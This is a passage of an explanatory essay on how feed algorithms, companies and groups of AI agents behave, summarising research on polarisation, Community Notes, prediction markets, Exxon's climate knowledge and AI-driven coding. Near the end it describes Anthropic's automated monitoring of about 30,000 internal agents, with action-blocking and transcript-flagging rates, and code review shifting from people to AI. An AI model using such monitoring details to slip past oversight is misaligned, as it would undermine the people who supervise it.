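| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
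|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The photograph ranks above the insult if a reply weighs the same as a like. The order changes when a reply weighs 1.5 times as much as a like, so the insult comes first at ten times, although the user is no more likely to reply than before.

When Twitter published much of its ranking code in spring 2023, its formula gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5. With those weights, B would outscore A by 0.695 to 0.185. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes the full formula, which covered ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

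Users' replies help train the next predictions, much as clicks do at Google. The author of post B also learns from them that insulting bakers gets attention.

### What people engage with and what they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested how this kind of ranking changed what people saw. They recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, plus the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

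The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users felt worse about their opponents after reading the chosen tweets. These tweets also made people slightly happier, so the algorithm favoured emotion in general, but anger dominated among political tweets.

Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the newest ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Engagement was a poor measure of what users wanted to read about politics, though the gap was modest. This gives some support to the goal claim, because users would have chosen differently on reflection, while Twitter's owners presumably welcomed the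 extra time.

Asking users what they want creates a different problem, because they may reject posts from the other side but keep posts that attack it. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by stated preference, the top ten became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because people had rejected tweets from the other side and tweets attacking their own side. Tweets hostile to the other side remained about as common. A platform might do better because it has millions of posts to choose from, while Milli and colleagues had about twenty per person.

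### The 2020 election experiments

To test whether a feed changes users' politics, researchers have to alter it for weeks, because reactions to single tweets do not show this. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics to do this during the 2020 US election. Some volunteers got the newest posts first for three months. Others saw no reshared posts, or fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a significant effect on political polarisation, according to UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023).

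Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) tested a newest-first feed with about 40,000 volunteers. Iyer (2023) summarises the results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with this feed spent less time on Facebook and Instagram, and liked and commented less. On Facebook, their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. The feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, knowledge of the election or turnout.

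*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

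Other experiments from the same project had similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) found that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation or political knowledge. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* also found no measurable effect from a cut of about 70% in exposure to sources that repeatedly published falsehoods.

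Removing posts from untrustworthy sources took out only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice, so anything they missed stayed in the feed.

### Facebook's emergency measures

The control groups in these experiments saw an ordinary Facebook feed for only part of the study period. Around the start of November 2020, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures against election misinformation. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% while these measures were in effect. They argued that Guess and colleagues had therefore made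 Facebook's usual algorithm look better than it was.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or 59.1 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm would have shown roughly 78 (59.1/0.76), which is 22% less than the chronological feed instead of 41%. The true correction is probably smaller because the measures began more than a month into the experiment. The calculation is also rough because the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently.

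Guess and colleagues agreed that their results applied only to the algorithm in use at the time, but stood by their conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been open about the changes to the algorithm. The project's independent observer recalled that the researchers had not discussed the changes widely.

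The criticism does little to explain why people's attitudes did not differ between the two feeds, because the emergency measures should have increased the difference in how much untrustworthy content the feeds showed. But Bagchi and colleagues are right about the more general problem that a platform can change its algorithm during an experiment without telling anyone, while researchers have to register their plans in advance.

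### Experiments on X without the company's help

Researchers can experiment on feeds without a platform's help by using a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this for ten days with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others.

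In the final version, which *Science* published in 2025, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is small, but it took only ten days, and nobody knows how long it lasts.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative rankings with the usual feeds. One favoured posts that challenge political stereotypes, and another added news. The researchers report that such changes can reduce polarisation without lowering engagement.

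These experiments tested rankings that researchers had designed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023, they paid users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

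People who switched to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of views on policy and current affairs. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change.

Turning the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. The group that had it turned off was three times as large as the group that had it turned on, and its estimate was precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift.

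In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7%. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people kept following accounts they had discovered through the algorithm, so they would have kept seeing those accounts' posts in a chronological feed.

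This explanation is plausible but not certain. Only 556 of the people who had started on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed. Those who had chosen that feed may also have differed from other users in ways the survey did not measure.

The conservative lean may not be due to Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022. The experiment took place about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump, and Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a right-wing lean when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016. The lean could arise without anybody choosing it, if conservative posts attract more engagement. To find out, researchers would need to know how the company set the weights and why.

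### Why attitudes may not follow the feed

One reason is that most people see little politics on Facebook. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, the share of posts from like-minded sources was 17.5 percentage points lower in the treated group. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw. If the reduction applied equally to these posts, it affected about 1.2% of the feed (0.175 × 0.069). Many of the replacement posts came from politically neutral sources, so few people heard much more from the other side.

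People also enter the experiment after years of television, conversation and scrolling. If the algorithm has already influenced which accounts they follow, turning it off leaves much of that influence in place.

An experiment on individual users also leaves everyone else's feed unchanged. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm, and posts by people who write what the algorithm promotes. The experiment may therefore miss part of the algorithm's effect. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to change the feed for whole communities.

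The studies also conflict less than the headlines suggest. The effect on X was 0.12 standard deviations, about the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. The two experiments also measured different outcomes, and people may revise their opinion of a foreign president much sooner than their opinion of the other party.

### A simulated network with the same faults

The experiments compare one feed with another, so they can't show what a network would be like without its algorithm. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg tried to find out by simulation in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). They built a very simple network whose users were language models, each with its own persona, that could post, repost and follow one another. No program predicted what each user would engage with, although posts that others had reposted were more likely to spread.

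Three familiar faults still appeared: users mostly followed others who shared their politics, a small elite received most of the attention, and political extremists had disproportionate influence. This probably happens because reposting brings a striking post to strangers, some of whom then follow its author and repost their next post. Larooij and Törnberg tried six remedies, which helped only modestly. Showing the newest posts first spread attention more evenly but made extreme posts more prominent.

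The simulation shows that reposting and following can be enough to produce these faults. Finding them on a real network is therefore not evidence that its ranking algorithm caused them. But the simulation can't show that real networks acquired their faults in this way. Language models have read a great deal of online argument, and a model playing a partisan may behave like a caricature of one. (The results may apply more directly to networks whose members really are AI agents.)

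A better test would be to predict a field experiment's result before anyone runs it. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) proposes a modest version of this, with simulated users helping researchers compare possible changes before paying for a trial with people.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) bases its simulation on real users' retweets. In the simulation, switching to a chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months covered, so the effect on engagement may depend on when researchers measure it.

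### Community Notes

X also runs a feedback loop with a different objective. In Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X attaches a note to a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

In simplified form, the program predicts each rating as

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

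It estimates people's viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. The last term accounts for people approving of a note because it suits their side, and X judges the note by how helpful it is once that effect is removed.

Suppose 80 raters lean left and 20 lean right. On the first note, 90% of the left and 10% of the right approve, for a total of 74 approvals. On the second, 65% of each side approve, for a total of 65. A simple vote would favour the first note. But if left is scored as +1 and right as −1, and everyone is equally generous, the first note's ratings are 0.5 plus or minus 0.4 for viewpoint, while the second's are 0.65 with no adjustment. The second note wins because its score before the viewpoint adjustment is higher.

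Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes, comparing posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. Once X attached a note, later reposts fell by about 46%, but total reposts over the post's whole life fell by only about 12%. The ratio of these figures (12/46) implies that about three-quarters of the reposts a post would have had without a note came before the note was attached.

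Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts when Twitter introduced the system more widely, probably because the notes came too late. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that X had published fewer than one in ten of the notes volunteers had written. Waiting for opponents to agree makes the notes more trustworthy but delays them, and opponents may never agree on the most divisive subjects.

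Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025 and adopted its own version of Community Notes. UTS reports that in March 2026 Meta's Oversight Board judged the notes an inadequate substitute.

AI could help with the delay. In July 2025 X began a trial that let AI programs write notes, while people continued to rate them. Soham De and colleagues (2024) had already used a language model to combine several existing notes into one. Participants preferred the combined note to the best existing one about 75% of the time. This is good evidence that AI can write notes people like, but weaker evidence that the notes are accurate, since people on both sides could like a well-written note that is wrong.

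Writing notes faster also doesn't speed up the ratings. If AI programs produce ten times as many notes for the same number of volunteers, each note may wait longer to be rated. X could let AI programs rate the notes as well, but their ratings might share the same errors, and the system would no longer measure agreement between people.

### Emotion and success

Musk's remark that networks succeed by provoking an emotional response fits much of this evidence. Twitter's ranking favoured emotional tweets, and people spent more time on the site when it was used. But in the music market experiment, people's choices reinforced one another through a download counter that did not measure emotion, so a network can produce runaway hits without appealing to primal drives.

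Facebook's experience suggests that a network doesn't have to reward every emotion to keep its users. From 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. Its staff later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Internal documents that the *Washington Post* reported on in 2021 show that people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and used Facebook as much as before.

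In January 2025 Musk drew a similar distinction, writing that X was promoting too much negativity, which increased the time people spent there but not the time they were glad to have spent.

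## What companies do better and worse than their members

Companies leave records of their forecasts, lifespans and internal arguments. Researchers can sometimes use these records to compare what a company did with what its members knew or wanted, which is much harder for a social network and its users.

### Betting on the company's own future

In a corporate prediction market, employees bet on questions such as whether a product will launch by 30 June. A contract pays $1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 70 cents, an engineer who thinks an on-time launch is 85% likely expects to make 15 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. The price therefore combines the traders' opinions, with more weight on those who bet more.

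Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous "Firm X", which their 2013 draft named as Koch Industries, an industrial conglomerate. At all three firms, the markets forecast better than the firm's own experts, with a mean squared error as much as 25% lower. A 25% reduction cuts the typical error by about 13% (√0.75 ≈ 0.87). If the experts typically missed a month's sales by 10,000 cars, the market would miss by about 8,700.

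This is good evidence for the performance claim, because the group and the experts answered the same questions about real business. It may slightly overstate how well the group did, because traders who have seen the experts' forecast start from the experts' work and only have to improve on it.

The traders also made predictable mistakes. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that Google's markets were too optimistic, especially on days when Google's shares rose. New employees tended to take the optimistic side of trades. People who sat within a few feet of one another traded alike, which is another example of correlated errors.

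Most companies that tried these markets gave them up. Information Transfer Economics (2015), a blog, reports the economist Robin Hanson's comment that whether the markets "worked" depends on what one means by the word, since the companies in the study had discontinued them. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a mixed record at Google and many other firms. Part of the reason may be the effort involved. Somebody has to write questions with clear answers, employees have to spend time trading, and a slightly better forecast may not change any decision.

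Hanson has long suggested a less innocent reason, which is that these markets take away managers' excuses. A manager whose project is late can't say that nobody saw it coming if the contract for an on-time launch has stood at 20 cents for months. If Hanson is right, the fate of these markets counts against the goal claim, at least in its simple form. A firm that pursued profit as steadily as a thermostat holds a temperature would keep a cheap tool that improved its forecasts, even if its managers disliked it.

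The published results also come only from firms that set up a market, attracted enough traders to produce useful data, and let economists see it.

### How long companies last

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies that traded publicly in North America between 1950 and 2009. Typically, about half of the companies that started trading in a given year were gone ten years later. The risk of disappearing hardly depended on how long a company had already lasted. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where the work was done, earlier researchers had disagreed about whether younger or older companies were more likely to die.

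A half-life of ten years means a risk of about 6.7% a year. Of 1,000 newly listed companies, about 500 would remain after 10 years, 125 after 30 and 31 after 50.

If companies got better at surviving with experience, their average risk of dying should fall with age. It should fall even if they learned nothing, because the weak ones die first. Suppose 500 fragile companies each have a 20% risk of dying every year and 500 sturdy ones have a 2% risk. The average risk starts at 11%. Ten years later, about 54 fragile and 409 sturdy companies are left, and the average risk is about 4%, although no company has become safer. A flat rate therefore suggests either that listed companies differ less in sturdiness than expected, or that they become slightly more fragile as they age.

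Daepp and colleagues counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting as a separate listed company, whatever the cause. Geoffrey West, one of the four researchers, reports in his book *Scale* (2017) that about 45% of the companies that disappeared had merged or been bought, and only about 9% had gone bankrupt or into liquidation. In a typical friendly purchase, the directors recommend the sale and the shareholders receive more than the market price of their shares. A company that sought its own survival would not agree to this so readily. Managers sometimes fight a takeover, but the risk of losing their jobs can explain their resistance without any corporate survival instinct.

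A company that is bought may keep its factories, staff and habits almost unchanged. Whether it still exists then depends on whether one cares about the legal entity or the way people work.

*Die Another Day* (2015), from the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, reports that the lifespan of American listed companies nearly halved in three decades. Its graph shows the average age at death, which can fall because more young companies are listed, even if the risk of dying stays the same. Suppose 7% of companies die each year regardless of age, and there are 100 companies aged 50 and 100 aged 10. Seven of each die, at an average age of 30. If 800 companies aged 2 are also listed, 56 of those die too, and the average age at death falls below 8. BCG also reports that the risk itself has risen, which this effect would not explain.

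All these figures leave out private companies, some of which have belonged to one family for centuries. Studies of long-lived companies also omit the companies that didn't last as long. The managers of the 31 companies that reached 50 may all say that they listened to their customers, but the other 969 may have listened just as carefully.

### What Exxon's scientists knew and what Exxon said

The oil company Exxon (ExxonMobil since 1999) is a well-documented example of the claim about goals. In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at the company, told its top managers that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. Exxon then hired climate scientists and built its own models.

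*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those from independent academic and government models. The scientists also rejected the possibility of a coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable around 2000.

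The company's public statements were very different. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. In 2000 it ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". Supran, quoted in the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), accuses the company of exaggerating uncertainties, criticising climate models and promoting a myth of global cooling. ExxonMobil has replied that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" draw the wrong conclusions, and that critics mistake internal debate for a settled view. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a critic of the company, paid for part of the research, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

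Exxon's scientists did their job about as well as the best scientists outside the company, but the company told the public less than they knew. Their findings reached people with the power to act on them, so the cause was not one of Davies's accountability sinks. Shareholders, and executives who were paid in shares, plausibly profited from any delay in regulation, though it is hard to show how much delay the company's public statements caused.

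On one reading, the company had a goal, selling oil, that overrode what its members knew and perhaps what many of them wanted. The behaviour was not limited to one group of people, which supports this reading. Supran and colleagues note that the American oil industry's largest trade association had known about warming since at least the 1950s, the coal industry since at least the 1960s, and General Motors and Ford since at least the 1970s.

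On the other reading, managers acted on ordinary incentives. They had well-paid jobs and shares that would lose value if governments restricted oil, and they said what suited them. Managers at the coal and car companies had the same incentives, so the similarity between firms fits this reading equally well.

The company's behavior after its leadership changed is more informative. After Raymond retired at the end of 2005, the company stopped funding some of the groups that disputed climate science, and in 2009 his successor, Rex Tillerson, endorsed a carbon tax, though he continued to stress uncertainty. In 2017, against the board's recommendation, 62% of the shareholder vote supported a proposal that the company report on the risks it faced from climate policy. In 2021 a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, persuaded shareholders to replace three directors. If the old policy had been a goal of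 the company itself, new leaders would probably have drifted back to it. The partial change suggests that the individuals mattered, although public pressure was growing over the same years and may also explain the change.

Minutes of private meetings would help decide between the two readings. If executives wrote that they would rather be candid but that it would do the company too much harm, and their successors wrote the same, the claim about goals would look stronger. Researchers could also compare oil companies that give their executives shares with those that don't. If the companies that give shares were much less candid, incentives would be the simpler explanation.

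Companies choose their managers, which offers one more argument for the claim that companies have goals of their own. If Exxon promoted only people who already doubted climate science or were willing to say they did, the company would keep behaving the same way after each manager retired, without overriding anyone's wishes. Personnel records might show whether this happened. Until someone checks, ordinary incentives seem the better explanation, because we need only assume what everyone already accepts about managers.

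Exxon is also an extreme case. Journalists searched for its old documents because its public statements were notorious, so the case cannot show how often companies contradict their own experts.

### A company that doubled its code

In all these cases people did nearly all of the thinking, but the machines' share is growing. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

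People are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on the 80% figure. Real gains could also leave profits unchanged, because if every firm in an industry writes its reports in half the time, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers.

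*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers at a software company, which are better data than a survey. The records cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked his engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed.

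The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Developers who started using AI produced about 12% more at first, and the gain grew as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. They are more confident that AI increased output than they are about the size of the increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it.

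The number of pull requests is a proxy objective, but the developers seem not to have inflated it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

Human review, the next step, did not keep up. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its starting level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. AI programs took over much of the reviewing. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that went through without human review rose about ninefold.

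Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That figure would not capture slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. The company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. In projects begun before 2022, the estimated gain was only 12% and could be due to chance. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what a typical company should expect.

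### Why 17 times the code gave 1.3 times the releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with similar developers a year earlier who had not yet adopted AI tools. The combined effect of three generations of these tools became smaller at almost every step between typing code and releasing a product.

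| What the developer produces | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Their explanation is that AI and people are complements here, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when neither input can replace the other at all and large when they are interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If a stage of production combines material *X* from the previous stage with human effort *H*, and both have equal weight, its output is then

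*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

With *X* and *H* both at 1, output is 1. If human effort stays at 1 and *X* rises to 2.8, output rises to 1.24. If *X* rises to 17.3, output is 1.26, and adding more *X* would not raise it further. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any weights produce a ceiling of this kind, much as in Amdahl's law. A company can raise the ceiling by increasing *H* or by changing the process to need less human effort.

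Earlier data show a similar gap. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, while programmers' output had risen by only 3.6%.

The last bottleneck may be outside the company. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps had not risen. Many of the apps may be bad, or customers may need time to find the good ones. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right, and the data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry.

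The bottleneck may not be permanent. The company that He and colleagues studied had handed much of its reviewing to AI, and near the end of the study it began to approve some changes automatically. Each such step removes a limit on speed, but also a person who might have caught a mistake. The end point would be a business run entirely by AI agents.

### An AI company measures itself

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone further in this direction than most firms. It says Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its products and systems. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. At this level, the AI can complete most of a task from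 a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic reported these figures itself, and its own models rated the work from internal records such as chat messages. The company may also have mixed motives, since a high figure impresses investors and alarms regulators. OpenAI similarly says it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

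Anthropic is another company that has sped up less than its parts. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. Such estimates are uncertain, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an earlier Anthropic report, warned that staff find it hard to give calibrated answers to surveys about speed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic too.

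Supervision has the same problem on a larger scale. In August, Anthropic's main internal platform ran about 30,000 agents at a time, and together they made more than a billion decisions. A monitoring program checked each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second program flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

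## Groups made up of AI agents

Anthropic's internal platform is already a collective made up mostly of machines, but outsiders can't experiment on it. Researchers have instead built smaller groups of agents in which they can change one thing at a time. There are also records of a few agent groups working in more realistic settings, but these usually lack a comparison group, so the experiments are better evidence about causes.

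### Conventions that no agent began with

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models can develop shared conventions with nobody in charge. They formed groups of 24 copies of one model and repeatedly paired two agents at random. Each agent picked a letter from a list, gained 100 points if its partner picked the same one, and lost 50 if not. The agents remembered only their last five rounds, and their instructions did not mention a group.

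With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of people in laboratory experiments also develop conventions this way. More surprisingly, the groups of agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when new agents had no preference between them.

For example, agents built on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, began by choosing Q and M about equally often. After two failures, an agent might have played Q against M and then M against Q, or the mirror image, M against Q and then Q against M. An unbiased agent that leaned towards M after one of these histories should lean equally towards Q after the other. Llama 3.1 chose M 55% of the time after the first and 85% after the second.

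In their third round, the agents chose M 56.3% of the time, averaged over the likely histories. When two such agents meet, both pick M in 31.7% of cases (0.563²) and both pick Q in 19.1%, so about 62% of their successes are on M. Agents almost always repeat a letter that has just succeeded, so M's lead grows until everyone uses it.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers have to test groups as well as individual models for bias. That seems right, but their figures show that the bias was present in each agent's response to its history. A tester who gave a single agent several different histories could have found it without building a group.

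They also tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. In a well-known experiment with people, it took about 25% of the group. Among the models, it ranged from 2% (1 agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 agents in a group of 24). Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started in full agreement on the weaker letter abandoned it without any stubborn agents.

Returning to the same outcome after a disturbance is one test for whether a group has a goal, but a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl also passes it. The experiment also does not show how agents would settle a question that mattered, because the letters meant nothing and all the agents in a group were copies of one model.

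*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) extends the game to groups that mix different models, and finds that the group adopts the stronger model's label. Language models tend to repeat whichever label is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more firmly. A strong model can therefore gain the kind of outsized influence that, in Golub and Jackson's theory, makes a group's consensus unreliable.

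Agents can also agree by chance. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes groups that reached agreement even though no answer was right and they weren't rewarded for agreeing. Chance mattered less in larger groups and when agents could share more information with one another. This doesn't necessarily make larger groups more accurate, because they may just settle more reliably on a bias their members share.

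### When several agents beat one

Most companies that use groups of agents want them to finish a job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and total budget of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.

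The groups were of four kinds. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In centralised groups, a coordinating agent handed out the work and checked it. In decentralised groups, the agents debated with one another. Hybrid groups had a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best group, relative to one agent | Worst group, relative to one agent |
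|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
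| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all the tasks and arrangements, groups did about as well as a single agent (0.3% worse), but the results varied greatly. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations. In Minecraft, making an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

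Groups probably did worse than single agents on sequential tasks because the token budget was fixed. Amdahl's law implies only that groups would gain little on such tasks. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a hybrid group took 44.3, so a budget of about 4,800 tokens left roughly 670 per turn for the single agent and 110 for the group. A company willing to pay for more tokens might therefore get better results from groups.

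The independent groups came last on five of the six tasks. This does not contradict the jury theorem, because the program that joined their answers never compared them or took a vote. The reported error amplification, 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times with a coordinator, estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, rather than how much more often the agents failed. Independent groups failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of only about 1.2.

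Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The table mostly fits this, though the best group still beat a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time. The statistical support is weaker than they suggest. When they allowed for having only six sets of tasks, the finding that groups do better where single agents do better held up, but the finding that extra agents help less in such cases, from which they calculated the 45%, became only suggestive. The 45% threshold is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a manager should still try one agent first and compare it with a group.

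Mixing different models did not help much either. In a small trial on the web task, centralised groups of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower than groups of only the strong model. Decentralised groups gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. Unlike the algorithms in Hong and Page's simulation, a language model searching the web often can't tell which of two answers is better.

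*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measures the overhead of coordination on software projects. Each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight agents, and more when there were more agents. A simple model gives the same pattern if a job takes 64 units of work, divided equally among the agents, and each agent also spends 1 unit keeping up with each of the others.

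- One agent uses 64 units.
- Eight agents use 8 + 7 = 15 units each, or 120 in total.
- Sixteen agents use 4 + 15 = 19 units each, or 304 in total.

In this model, eight agents working at the same time finish more than four times as fast as one but cost almost twice as much. The fastest number of agents is about eight, and the cheapest is one.

### Is there a society inside one model?

A single model might also get some of the benefits of a group without exchanging messages. Companies train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer, and this working often reads like an argument. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that the models reason better because they simulate several people debating.

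Researchers collected the written reasoning of two AI models on 8,262 problems and used another AI model to look for signs of conversation in it. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two reasoning models, asked and answered its own questions about 35 percentage points more often than a comparable ordinary model, even when the texts were equally long. The link between this dialogue and better reasoning is a correlation, and the training that produced the dialogue may have improved the reasoning in some other way.

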